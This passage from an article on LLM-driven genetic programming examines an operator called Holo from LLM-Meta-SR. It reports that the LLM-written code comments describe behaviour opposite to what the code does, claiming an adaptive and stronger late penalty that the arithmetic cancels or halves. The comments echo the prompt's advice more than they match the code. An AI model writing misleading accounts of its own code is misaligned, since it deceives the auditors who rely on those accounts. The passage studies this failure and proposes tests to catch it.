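LLMs also write comments, and a convincing comment can be wrong. Another operator from *LLM-Meta-SR*, called Holo, has a clear example in its published code. Holo chooses pairs of formulas and penalises large ones. The penalty depends on t, which rises from 0 at the start of the GP run to 1 at the end:

*penalty = (size + height) × (0.4 + 0.6t) / (40 + 60t)*

This penalty is (size + height)/100 throughout the run, although a comment labels it adaptive. The time terms cancel because 40 + 60t is always 100 times (0.4 + 0.6t). The LLM blended the formulas from Holo's two parents. The corresponding penalty rises during the run in one parent and falls in the other.

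When Holo picks the second formula of each pair, it divides the penalty by 5 in the first half of the run and by 10 in the second, which halves the pressure against large formulas. The comment on that line reads "stronger complexity pressure late", which is the opposite of what happens.

The prompt included advice to vary selection pressure over the run, and the comments match that advice better than they match the code. An auditor who trusted the comments would think that Holo becomes stricter about size over time. The LLM also made the first formula depend on t in a way that, like x − x, adds length but has no effect.

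Selection can't remove false comments, because they don't affect the score. Holo contained wrong comments but still performed better than the operators that experts had designed. The length rule in *LLM-Meta-SR* doesn't help either, since it ignores comments.

Peitek and colleagues point out that poor comments can do more harm than none. But deleting all comments would remove useful explanations, so it is better to turn the important ones into tests where possible. In Holo's case, a test that calculated the pressure against large formulas at the start and end of a run, and checked that it had increased, would have failed at once.

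### Does the model restrain growth by itself?

The evidence suggests that an LLM restrains growth only partly. It avoids the enormous trees of classical GP, and Pelleriti and colleagues measured modest growth in several LLM-driven searches. An LLM can also simplify code when instructed to. But when selection used only the score, the programs in *LLM-Meta-SR* became much longer without scoring better, even though the prompt asked for concise logic.

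The results fit the view that length also has to count in selection, but they don't prove it. The stated limit of 30 lines may have prevented much of the growth, since the programs exceeded it by much less than they grew without bloat control. A better experiment would run four versions of the same search: one with no bloat control, one with only a limit in the prompt, one with only length in selection, and one with both. All four would use the same survival rule and have far more than three runs each.

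That experiment would still measure only length. To find out whether the model keeps code readable, researchers would also have to give people the final programs, with and without the model's comments, and count the faults they find. Holo would be a good test case, because a reader without the comments might be more likely to work out what the penalty really does.
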